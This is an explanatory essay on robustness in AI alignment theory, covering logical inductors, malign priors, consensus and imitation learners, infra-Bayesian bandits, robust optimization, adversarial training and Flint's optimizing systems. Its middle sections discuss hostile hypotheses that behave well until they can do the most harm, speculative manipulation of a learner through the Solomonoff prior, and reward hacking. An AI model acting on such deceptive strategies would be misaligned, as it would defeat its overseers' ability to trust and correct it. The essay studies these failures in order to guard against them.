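### Why no program can be fully coherent

A person whose probabilities obey all the laws of probability is *coherent*, and coherence is much harder to achieve in mathematics than in betting on the weather. One law is that if *A* implies *B*, *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that if a statement such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it in formal logic. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 =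 2. A bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that a reasoner doesn't to make a Dutch book against her.

No computer program can be coherent about all of mathematics, which would mean assigning probability 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every refutable one. Suppose a program did this. We could then write a second program that runs the first to get the probability that the second program will print 0. If that probability is above one half, the second program prints 1, and otherwise it prints 0. Running the second program proves what it prints, so the first program should have assigned probability 1 if the output is 0, and probability 0 if the output is 1. But it assigns at most one half in the first case and more than one half in the second.

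### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI looked for a weaker requirement that a program could meet. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem prover also publishes a growing list of theorems. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

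The adversaries are traders, programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader must work out its orders for day *n* in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. Without this rule, a trader could profit at every price from a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, by buying it below 50 cents and selling it otherwise. With the rule, a trader that switches from buying to selling as the price rises must do neither at some price in between.

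We judge a trader by valuing its holdings in every possible world that the published theorems don't yet rule out. The trader *exploits* the market if there is a limit to how far these values fall below zero but no limit to how high they rise. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and such a market is called a *logical inductor*.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem prover publishes a proof on day 10, the trader is never more than $5 down. After 1,000 days it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000. Its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day, so the trader exploits the market.

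A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. In another example from Garrabrant and colleagues, neither of two sentences can be proved, but a proof exists that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares in the first at 20 cents each and ten in the second at 30 cents each. It pays $5 for shares worth at least $10 in every remaining world. If it could repeat this purchase forever, it would exploit the market, even though no share ever pays out.

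The criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch books in two ways. It applies only to traders that run in polynomial time, and it allows them to win money as long as their winnings stay bounded. A logical inductor can therefore make many mistakes, provided that no polynomial-time trader can make unbounded profits from them. Limiting the adversary's computing power makes possible a guarantee that could not otherwise be given, as it does with error-correcting codes.

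Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet the criterion. Because orders are continuous, there are always prices at which a given trader makes no trades. Their program combines many traders into one, adding more each day, and sets prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

### What a logical inductor guarantees

Many other properties follow from this one criterion. The usual proof is to assume that the market lacks the property and then describe a trader that would exploit the failure.

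*Timely learning* is a good example. Suppose that a program always prints 0, 1 or 2 but takes far more than *n* days to run on input *n*, and that no general proof covers all its inputs. For each *n*, the statement "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" is then easy to write down but slow to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, even though the proof may arrive centuries later. If the price were below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof, and make at least a cent. It would never risk more than $1 at a time, and its profits would have no limit.

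They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

*Calibration* means that about 80% of the statements priced at 80 cents turn out to be true. A reasoner can fake this by pricing some certainties at 80 cents to make up for overconfidence elsewhere, so *unbiasedness* is more useful. Take any easily generated list of statements that the theorem prover will eventually settle, and let *truth* be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Then

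average of (price − truth) over the first *n* statements

approaches 0 as *n* grows, if it settles down at all. The same holds for any selection from the list that a fast program can make, even if the program looks at the prices first. Demski took this to mean that the prices will be good even if the theorem prover is biased and shows evidence for one side more often than the other.

The condition "if it settles down at all" is necessary. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is too far along to compute. A sensible reasoner prices each statement at 50 cents. But each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so at least 90% of the statements so far are true at the end of a true cluster, and at most about 10% are true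 at the end of a false one. The reasoner looks badly biased most of the time, although nobody could have done better. The average bias does approach 0 if a fast program can determine whether the earlier statements are true before the reasoner has to price the next one.

The price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept swinging between two levels, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are fully coherent, meaning they obey all the laws of probability.

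These guarantees all concern the long run. Changing a logical inductor's prices on the first million days would not stop it from being a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their program as theoretically interesting but impractical, since it uses computing power inefficiently and has only poor bounds on how soon its prices become accurate.

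Demski thought the criterion looked much like a robustness result, and one commenter on his essay went further. According to this commenter, logical inductors apply a general method of robust learning that has little to do with logic. The method combines many experts so that they watch one another and bet against any expert who behaves well for a long time and then suddenly turns on the others. On this account, logic happened to be rich enough to contain such adversaries, which ordinary learning methods couldn't handle. The commenter also thought this connection to robustness was much stronger than the one Demski drew from Dutch books, which show only that an incoherent person could lose money.

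The proofs support this view because they depend on what traders can earn and use the theorem prover only to settle the bets. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that their program strongly resembles popular statistical methods that combine many predictors.

### Hostile hypotheses

The commenter added that logical induction doesn't solve the *benign induction* problem, in which a hypothesis makes good predictions until a bad prediction would do the most harm.

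A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a weight, and after each observation multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened. Suppose that a bad hypothesis starts with ten times the weight of a good one, and that the two make identical predictions for 1,000 days, so their weights stay at ten to one. On day 1,001, the good hypothesis predicts that a bridge will collapse, and the bad one predicts that it will stand. A learner with only these two hypotheses will be 91% confident that the bridge will stand. The bad hypothesis loses all its weight when the bridge collapses, which is too late to prevent the harm. The logical induction criterion allows this kind of mistake too, because one bad prediction is a bounded loss.

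Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that such hypotheses could arise without anyone planting them. His argument concerns the *Solomonoff prior*, an idealized starting point for learning that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains, some of these programs simulate universes, and a few of those universes could contain intelligent beings. If the beings worked out that someone was using their universe to make predictions, they would have an incentive to influence that person's decisions by changing what happens there.

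*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers several remedies and finds none convincing. One is to give more weight to the possibility that the learner is somewhere its predictions greatly influence the universe. But this would require knowing in advance which parts of the universe matter, and the beings could exploit any mistake. The scenario is very speculative, and some commenters doubted parts of it. Still, the weakness in Bayesian learning doesn't depend on the scenario, because the bridge calculation gives the same result if the bad hypothesis is wrong by accident.

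A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* divided the problem into two parts. The first is to make sure the correct hypothesis has a weight comparable to the weights of the bad ones. The second is to make good decisions when the learner can't tell the correct hypothesis from the bad ones.

### Answering only when the hypotheses agree

Demski described a possible solution to the second part called the *consensus algorithm*. It takes the hypotheses with the most weight and gives a probability only if their probabilities all agree to within a small tolerance. The idea comes from KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner must report when it is uncertain.

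Suppose there are a hundred leading hypotheses with equal weights, only one of them good, and the tolerance is 0.02. The good hypothesis gives a probability of 0.70 to some event, and the other 99 all give 0.95. A weighted average would be about 0.95, almost entirely determined by the bad hypotheses. The consensus algorithm gives no answer, because 0.70 and 0.95 are too far apart. Whenever it does answer, the answer is within 0.02 of the good hypothesis's probability, however many bad hypotheses there are and however well their predictions are coordinated.

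However, any one of the bad hypotheses can also prevent an answer by assigning a probability slightly too far from the rest, which Demski found concerning. For example, the algorithm might answer every question about a bridge for years and then give no answer on the day when the good hypothesis predicts a collapse.

How often the learner can be made to stay silent depends on whether it finds out the truth afterwards. In the simplest case, every hypothesis predicts "yes" or "no" with certainty, and the learner discards any that is wrong. Each silence means that at least one hypothesis disagreed with the good one, so the truth eliminates at least one bad hypothesis. The 99 bad hypotheses can therefore cause at most 99 silences. But each silence may eliminate only one of them, and all 99 silences can come when silence does the most harm.

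Declining to act is safer for a program if a person can step in. Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. One version of this rule gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis gives a driver a 0.9 probability of braking and a 0.1 probability of swerving, while another gives 0.5 to each. The program then brakes with probability 0.5, swerves with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.4. If either hypothesis is correct, the program is never more likely than the driver to take any particular action on its own.

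Cohen and Hutter proved a limit on how likely the program is to cause an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. They also proved that its requests for help rapidly become rarer. Cohen and colleagues use a similar imitator in their proposal for language models. They count a hypothesis as leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all heavier ones. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and an α of 0.1, only the first three qualify. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies similar caution to blocking dangerous actions, by searching for plausible hypotheses that give a pessimistic estimate of the harm an action might do.

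In an online debate with Cohen, a critic raised three objections to the consensus approach. The first was that a developer who used neural networks as the hypotheses might have to train and run a hundred of them instead of one. Cohen replied that any good search for hypotheses has to consider many candidates anyway, so the learner only needs to keep the runners-up. The critic answered that training a neural network adjusts a single hypothesis step by step rather than comparing many candidates. Cohen considered this an unsolved but possibly tractable problem.

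The critic's second objection was that hostile hypotheses could choose when the program asks for help and might use the timing to manipulate people. Cohen thought this gave them very little power, since a hypothesis that makes a deliberate error soon loses its place. He also suggested adding a few requests at random times.

The third objection seems the most serious. The guarantee requires a good hypothesis to remain among the leaders forever, but no hypothesis that fits in a computer is right about everything in a person's life. Suppose a good hypothesis happens to be right about someone's opinions on flowers, and a bad one happens to be right about her opinions on butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important to her, the good hypothesis may lose so much weight that it drops out of the leaders, and the remaining ones can agree on something harmful. Cohen's proof covers all times at once,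 but it assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, relaxes this assumption. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for everything the learner might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may describe only part of the world. For example, it might require every second digit in a sequence to be 1 and place no constraint on the others. It therefore corresponds to a set of probability distributions, one for every way of filling in what it leaves out. Statisticians call such a set a *credal set* if it is closed and convex, meaning that it contains its boundary and every mixture of its members.

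The agent judges each policy by its worst case over the set:

value of a policy = the minimum of its expected utility over all distributions in the set.

It then chooses the policy with the highest value. Suppose that a family can have a picnic, worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, or go to the cinema, worth 5 in any weather. If they know only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%, the expected utility of the picnic is between 4 and 7. Its value is the lowest of these, 4, so they go to the cinema. If they learn that the chance of rain is at most 45%, the value of the picnic rises to 5.5, and they have the picnic.

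This rule includes both expected and guaranteed performance as special cases. If the set contains a single distribution, the agent maximizes expected utility. If it contains every distribution, only the worst outcome matters, as in the networks of computers. In the full theory, according to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), each member of the set also has an offset, a number added to the expected utility.

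An agent also has to learn which hypothesis is correct. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied this in a *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms and sees only the outcome of the arm it chose. In her version, each arm has its own credal set, which the learner doesn't know. In every round an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set, and chance then draws the outcome from that distribution. Over *T* rounds, the regret is

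*T* × *V* − expected total reward,

where *V* is the highest value of any arm, calculated with the true credal sets.

This benchmark is fairly weak. Suppose that one arm wins with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and another wins with probability 0.5. Then *V* is 0.5, and a learner that always chooses the second arm has no regret, even if the first would have won 90% of the time. But the learner must do well under every hypothesis that is true. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that this lets it benefit from a favorable environment. If one of its hypotheses is that the first arm always wins with probability 0.9, and that is true, then low regret requires an average reward close to 0.9. Appel and Kosoy use the weaker benchmark because the usual comparison, with the best policy in hindsight, can make regret grow exponentially with the length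 of the task.

Their examples include a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects will move, but not what people will do. The framework allows people to react to the robot's earlier actions, because the adversary can see the whole history. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for learning the credal sets imitates a prediction market, which is some evidence that betting among predictors is useful for robust learning outside logic.

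The table lists the main regret bounds, omitting logarithmic and some other factors. *Z* is the dimension of the hypothesis class. In the third row, the learner goes through *T* episodes of *H* steps each, in a world with *S* states and *A* actions.

| Source | Problem | Regret grows as | Polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear bandits | *Z*²√*T* | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear bandits | *Z*√*T* | No |
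| Appel and Kosoy | Episodes with finitely many states | *H*√(*S*³*AT*) | No |

For the problem in the last row, the best earlier bound grew in proportion to *T* to the power of two thirds. Under that bound, a learner needs eight times as many episodes to halve its average regret, compared with four times as many under the new bound.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found the first fast algorithm for a problem of this kind. The arms and outcomes must form balls in Euclidean space, and the reward must be a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The algorithm's regret also grows as √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than √*T*, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with that lower bound.

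The paper first explains a simpler algorithm with more regret. It starts by assuming that the adversary can do very little, and chooses the arm with the best worst case under that assumption. It then plays this arm for a block of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average is outside the range that its current estimate of the adversary's options allows, it enlarges that estimate. It never has to learn about options that the adversary doesn't use. Over *T* rounds, the regret grows roughly as *n* + *T*/√*n*, because longer blocks waste more rounds on a bad arm but give more accurate averages. For a million rounds, the best block length is about 10,000, which makes both terms 10,000.

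The fast algorithm may not extend much further. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for them is unlikely to exist. A learner in a bandit problem can also recover from mistakes, because every round offers the same choices however badly the last one went. Regret proportional to √*T* allows a learner to lose the equivalent of about a thousand rounds in a million. That loss is small when the learner is choosing advertisements, but a learner that could destroy something irreplaceable in a single round would need a different guarantee.

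## How does robustness differ from robust optimization?

Robustness is a property that systems and decisions have to varying degrees, however they came about. If six computers are connected in a ring and any one fails, the other five stay connected, even if the person who laid the cables never thought about failures. Robust optimization, as mathematicians use the phrase, is a procedure that searches for the decision with the best guaranteed performance. Demski gave the same name to an unsolved problem in AI design. Alex Flint, who also writes about AI alignment, uses "robust" to describe processes that still reach their target after something disturbs them.

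| Term | What it is | What may go wrong | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A property of a given system or decision | Any perturbation in a stated set | Good performance under all of them |
| Robust optimization (mathematics) | A search for a decision | The data may differ from the estimates | The best guaranteed performance available |
| Robust optimization (alignment) | An unsolved design problem | The system's values may be wrong | An outcome that isn't too bad by the designer's true values |
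| Robust optimizing system (Flint) | A process that moves towards a target | Something disturbs it on the way | It still reaches the target |

Something can be robust without being the result of robust optimization. Logical inductors are robust because no fast trader can exploit them, but the logical induction criterion doesn't single out a best set of prices. Robust optimization can also produce a decision that isn't robust by any ordinary standard. If every available bridge design would collapse in a strong wind, robust optimization will still return one of them.

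### The robust counterpart

An ordinary optimization problem treats its data as exact. For example, a manufacturer enters prices, demand and machine speeds, and an algorithm returns the cheapest production plan. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, 2018) gives three reasons why the data are often wrong. Some measurements are imprecise, some data (such as next year's demand) don't exist yet, and whoever carries out the plan may not follow it exactly.

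Small errors can ruin an optimal solution. In one of Ben-Tal's examples, a designer chooses how much power to send to each antenna in an array of 40 so that the combined signal is strong in some directions and weak in others. With exact power levels, the signal in the unwanted directions stays below about 0.02, compared with about 1 in the intended direction. But the design relies on huge signals that almost exactly cancel, so slightly wrong power levels raise the unwanted signal into the hundreds.

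Mathematicians call the robust version of a problem its *robust counterpart*. With *X*(*a*, *p*) as the performance of decision *a* under perturbation *p*, it is

maximize *t* over all decisions *a*, subject to *X*(*a*, *p*) ≥ *t* and *a* satisfying every constraint under *p*, for all *p* in *P*.

The number *t* is the guaranteed performance. A constraint might limit the stress in a beam or the hours in a working day. A decision that satisfies all the constraints for every *p* in *P* is *robust feasible*, even if it performs badly. The *robust optimal* decision is the robust feasible one with the highest guaranteed performance.

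*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2011) contrasts robust optimization with sensitivity analysis, which starts from a finished solution and measures how much its objective value changes when the data shift slightly. Robust optimization allows for errors in the data, which may be large, before choosing a solution.

Ben-Tal states three assumptions behind the standard form. The decision maker must fix every decision before seeing the data, no constraint may be violated, and she is responsible for the consequences only if the data stay within *P*.

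A version of another of his examples shows that fixing everything in advance can be expensive. Suppose that two towns each have a warehouse, and that total demand will be at most 1,000 crates but might all come from either town. A company that has to stock both warehouses in advance needs 1,000 crates in each, or 2,000 in total. If it could wait for the orders, 1,000 would be enough.

### From Wald to a budget of errors

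The idea of choosing the option with the best worst case is older than robust optimization. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald made it part of a general theory of decisions. In 1973, Allen Soyster applied it to linear optimization, where the objective and constraints are sums of variables multiplied by coefficients. His model protected against all uncertain coefficients taking their worst values at once, which tends to produce very cautious solutions.

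Interest in robust optimization grew rapidly in the late 1990s, after work by Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski and by Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues. They used ellipsoidal perturbation sets, which exclude cases where many coefficients are close to their worst values at once. According to Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, much of the motivation came from control engineering, and fast new algorithms for convex problems helped make the approach practical. In the early 2000s, Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced a simpler limit, which lets the designer set the level of protection by choosing the maximum number of coefficients that may deviate from their estimates.

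### Two projects

Suppose an investor divides her money between two projects. Project A returns 12 but may lose up to 8 of that, and project B returns 9 but may lose up to 2. If she puts a share *x* of her money in A and nothing goes wrong, she earns 12*x* + 9(1 − *x*) = 9 + 3*x*. This grows with *x*, so the plain optimum is to put everything in A.

If both projects can be hit, the most she can lose is 8*x* + 2(1 − *x*), so her guarantee is 7 − 3*x*. She should put everything in B, which guarantees 7.

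If only one can be hit, the guarantee *t* has to satisfy two conditions:

*t* ≤ 9 − 5*x* (the adversary hits A),

*t* ≤ 7 + 5*x* (the adversary hits B).

Adding them gives 2*t* ≤ 16, so no division of the money can guarantee more than 8. Putting 20% in A guarantees exactly 8. The adversary could also inflict less than the maximum loss, so there are infinitely many perturbations, but only these two extreme ones matter. A reduction of this kind often makes a robust counterpart solvable.

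| Share in A | Return if nothing goes wrong | Guarantee, one project hit | Guarantee, both hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 9.6 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 0% | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Bertsimas and Sim used the term *price of robustness* for the performance that a decision maker gives up for protection. If all goes well, the investor earns 9.6 with protection against one hit and 12 without it. This protection therefore costs her 2.4, but it raises her guarantee from 4 to 8. Protection against two hits costs her 3 and raises her guarantee from 4 to 7.

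She doesn't need to know the budget exactly. Suppose a budget of 0.5 lets the adversary inflict half of the largest possible loss on one project, or a quarter of it on each. By the same conditions, she should put everything in A if the budget is below 0.375, everything in B if it is above 1.625, and 20% in A if it is anywhere in between.

### What protection costs in practice

Bertsimas and colleagues measured the price of robustness for an investor choosing among ten assets, using 300 months of past returns. The investor wants a high expected return and a low probability of losing money. The researchers first treated the past returns as the true distribution and solved the problem exactly for eight levels of expected return, which took about 5.2 hours on a laptop. They then solved 600 robust versions, using three kinds of perturbation set, in just under ten minutes.

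When future returns followed the historical distribution, the exact solutions reduced the probability of a loss by at most 2–3% compared with the better two kinds of robust solution. The third kind was more cautious and generally did worse. When Bertsimas and colleagues altered each return at random by up to 1%, the exact solution came first in only one of the eight cases. With changes of up to 2%, at least one robust solution always beat it. The most cautious solutions hardly changed even at 5%. This was a single random trial, although Bertsimas and colleagues describe the results as typical.

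The loss in objective value from requiring robustness depends heavily on the perturbation set. Ben-Tal's example has 199 risky assets, each of which could lose money, and a bank account that pays 5%. If all the assets can have their worst returns at once, the robust optimal decision is to leave everything in the bank. His second set allows at most ten assets to have their worst returns at once, and similarly limits combinations of smaller deviations. The robust optimal portfolio then earns at least 12% with probability at least 99.5%, provided the returns vary independently.

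This probability is much higher than the size of the set suggests. If each return is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the actual returns will almost always be outside the set, because so many of them deviate somewhat. But the good and bad deviations mostly cancel, and the investor falls short only if they combine to hurt her particular portfolio. The cancellation depends on the returns being independent, so 99.5% would be far too optimistic in a crash where most assets fall together.

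### Problems that are too hard to solve exactly

A robust counterpart may be much harder to solve than the original problem. Finding the shortest route through a road network is easy. But if a driver has two tables of travel times, one for weekdays and one for holidays, Bertsimas and colleagues report that finding the route whose slower time is as short as possible is NP-hard. If instead any ten roads might each be delayed by a known amount, the driver can find the best worst-case route by solving at most one more ordinary shortest-route problem than there are roads. A larger perturbation set can therefore be easier to handle if it has a convenient shape. Ben-Tal shows that in other problems, even checking whether a given decision is robust feasible is NP-hard.

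Researchers who train neural networks usually face the harder kind of problem. Mądry, in *Machine Learning*, shows a picture that a classifier identifies as a pig with 91% confidence. After someone adds a faint pattern of noise, the classifier identifies it as an airliner with 99% confidence. *Adversarial training* tries to prevent this by solving

minimize over *θ* the average over training pictures of [the maximum over *δ* of loss(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)].

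Here *θ* stands for the network's adjustable numbers, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label and *δ* for a change within the budget. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In practice, the training program alternates between searching for a *δ* that raises the loss on each picture and adjusting *θ* to reduce the loss on the changed pictures.

This has the same form as the investor's problem, except that it minimizes a loss instead of maximizing a return. It also mixes worst-case and average-case reasoning, since it takes the worst change to each picture and then averages the loss over the pictures.

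Mądry says success requires a network with enough capacity and a reliable way to find bad perturbations. If the search is unreliable, optimization can make matters worse. Suppose our investor uses a careless adversary that always hits whichever project holds more money. With 49% in A, this adversary hits B, and she seems guaranteed 9.45. A competent adversary would hit A and leave her with 6.55, which is less than she could guarantee by putting everything in B. She ended up at 49% because she over-optimized a proxy, the apparent guarantee, and so favoured decisions whose weaknesses the careless adversary misses.

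Adversarial training carries the same risk. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) point out in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that the usual methods look for harmful changes by following the slope of the loss and may miss the worst ones.

### When the adversary has the wrong objective

A second difficulty would remain even if the search were perfect. The designer wants few wrong labels, but the number of wrong labels changes in jumps, so it has no slope for the usual training methods to follow. These methods therefore use a smooth substitute, such as −log₂ of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is at least 1 whenever the network mislabels a picture, so a low average loss means few mistakes. But the loss can also be high on a picture that the network labels correctly.

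Suppose the adversary can change a picture of a pig in two ways. After the first change, the network gives 40% to "pig", 30% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", so the label is still right, and the loss is 1.32. After the second, it gives 45% to "pig" and 55% to "cat", so the label is wrong, but the loss is only 1.15. An adversary that maximizes the loss chooses the first change, so the network never trains on the one that causes the error.

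Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove that using such a substitute for both players voids all guarantees about the trained network's robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the same argument, notes that substitutes have been used for decades in ordinary machine learning because they do provide guarantees there. The remedy is to have the network minimize the smooth loss while the adversary looks for actual mistakes. This repairs the theory, but Robey and colleagues report that networks trained this way are about as robust as those from standard adversarial training.

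The new method did avoid *robust overfitting*, in which a network resists attacks on its training pictures much better than attacks on new ones. Mądry shows that this gap is large for standard adversarial training, while the gap in ordinary accuracy is small. He also cites a theorem that partly explains the large gap. For some kinds of data, a single example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but the number needed to train a robust one grows with the number of measurements in each example. A network can thus solve the min-max problem well on its training data and still lack the robustness on new data that the designer wanted.

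### Choosing the worst distribution

*Distributionally robust optimization* lets the adversary choose a probability distribution instead of a single perturbation:

minimize over *θ* the maximum over distributions *Q* in a stated set of the expected loss under *Q*.

An infra-Bayesian agent's rule has this form too, with utility in place of loss. Sinha and colleagues use the set of distributions within a certain distance of the one that produced the data. They measure distance by how far the data must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary can therefore concentrate all its changes on the most vulnerable pictures, whereas standard adversarial training limits the change to each picture.

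This problem is also too hard to solve for most networks, so Sinha and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a penalty that grows with distance. The adversary may move a picture any distance, and it maximizes the loss minus the penalty. If the network's response is smooth and the penalty is high enough, this quantity has only one peak, so the program can find the adversary's best move by climbing, without getting stuck on a lower peak.

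The method certifies an upper limit on the expected loss under the worst distribution within a given distance. It takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training, similar to other forms of adversarial training. But its high penalty on changes to the data keeps those changes small, so the method works only for what Sinha and colleagues call small to moderate amounts of robustness. For larger changes, the designer must train without a proof.

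### Demski's problem

Demski introduced his three research areas by starting with the simplest plan, which is to have the AI do whatever has the most value, and then raising one objection after another.

The first is that nobody can say exactly what has value. *Value learning* is the problem of getting a system to learn this from people. The system needs concepts such as "human" and must allow for human error, so that when it sees someone stub a toe on a coffee table, it doesn't conclude that the person wanted to.

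The second objection is that the learned values will probably be somewhat wrong, which is the starting point of *robust optimization*. Demski listed three parts of it:

- Transparency means that people can see what a system is aiming at and why it chose an action, so they have a chance to notice a mistaken goal before it does damage.
- Corrigibility means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't try to prevent them.
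- Planning under moral uncertainty means choosing actions sensibly while unsure what is good. Demski had in mind rules other than maximizing expected value, such as quantilizing.

Even if an AI had the right values and a safe way to pursue them, the problem of *naturalized agency* would remain unsolved. Standard theories describe an agent that stands outside its world and can model all of it. A real AI would be part of a world larger than itself, could rewrite its own program, and would have to reason about its own destruction.

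Demski thought that value learning was closest to what people want but had seen the least progress. Solving robust optimization might make solving value learning unnecessary. He thought naturalized agency was furthest from the goal but perhaps the quickest way to clear up the confusions blocking the other two. Logical induction, his main example of progress on naturalized agency, is a robustness result, and so is quantilization, which belongs to robust optimization. He therefore saw robustness as a way of thinking that helps with more than one of the problems.

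In mathematics, a robust optimization problem has a definite answer once someone specifies the decisions, the performance measure and the perturbation set. In Demski's problem, nobody knows how to specify them. He hoped that enough separate robustness results might eventually suggest a "Robust Optimization Criterion" that would imply all the desired properties, much as one criterion implies many properties of logical inductors. Corrigibility also conflicts with Ben-Tal's first assumption, because it is meant to let people change course later and the standard robust counterpart fixes every decision in advance.

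### Optimizing against every plausible goal

The perturbation in robust optimization can also be an error in the goal. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) solve a problem of this kind in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They assume the true reward and the proxy reward have a correlation of *r* under a trusted reference policy. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means no linear relationship. The adversary can choose any true reward with the stated correlation, and the system looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance.

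Liu and colleagues found a formula for the worst case. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. If *m* is the new policy's average proxy reward, then

guaranteed improvement over the reference policy = *r* × *m* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*χ*² − *m*²).

*χ*² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. For a single choice among actions, it is the sum of (*P*(*a*) − *D*(*a*))²/*D*(*a*), where *P* and *D* are the probabilities under the new and reference policies. For longer tasks, it compares how often each policy takes each action in each state.

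In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely actions with proxy utilities from 0.1 to 100, suppose *r* is 0.9. A maximizer has an *m* of 1.73 and a *χ*² of 999, so its true reward could be 12.2 standard deviations below the reference policy's average. The best policy against this adversary never takes actions in roughly the lower half by proxy utility, and its probabilities rise linearly with proxy utility above that point. It guarantees an improvement of about 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for a 0.1-quantilizer, which is optimal against a different adversary.

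The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set. If the real correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the policy in this example would still do slightly better than the reference policy in the worst case. At 0.3, it could do about 0.2 standard deviations worse than the reference policy. As with quantilizers, there is no guarantee for a policy that does anything the reference policy never does.

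In tests across five environments, the method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. This was expected, since the new method optimizes for the worst case directly. Its average reward was also higher, and varied less, over a large range of correlations, which is more informative. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the worst-case reward shows which features the policy is most vulnerable to. This helps a little with transparency. Most of the work addresses only the third item on Demski's list, planning under uncertainty about what is good, and a system trained this way is not necessarily corrigible.

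### Processes that recover

Flint uses "optimizing" to describe a physical process instead of a calculation. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any state in a larger set, called the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. A building crew is an example. If someone removes a wall during the night, the crew replaces it, and the finished house still matches the blueprint. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

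One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with 0.5 halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. Overwriting it with −1 would lead the program to −1.414, so Flint overstates its robustness when he describes it as recovering from any such change. Recovery is guaranteed only within the basin of attraction, which serves as the perturbation set.

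A system can be robust in this sense without solving a robust optimization problem in the mathematical sense, and the reverse is also possible. The square root program is a robust optimizing system, but it doesn't solve a robust optimization problem, because its data contain no uncertainty. The investor solved a robust optimization problem by adding two inequalities, but her calculation wouldn't correct itself if she copied a number wrongly. One commenter on Flint's proposal objected that it excludes programs that find an optimum in a single algebraic step, although people would normally call them optimizers.

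Flint measures robustness by how many aspects of a system can be disturbed, and by how much, before it stops moving toward its target. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a barrier can stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom can help it past the barrier. The robot also adds a weakness, because changing a single bit of its memory might disable it. A different small change could reverse a sign in its program, making it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley instead. By Flint's definition, the system would be just as robust as before.

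## Is robustness necessary for robust optimization?

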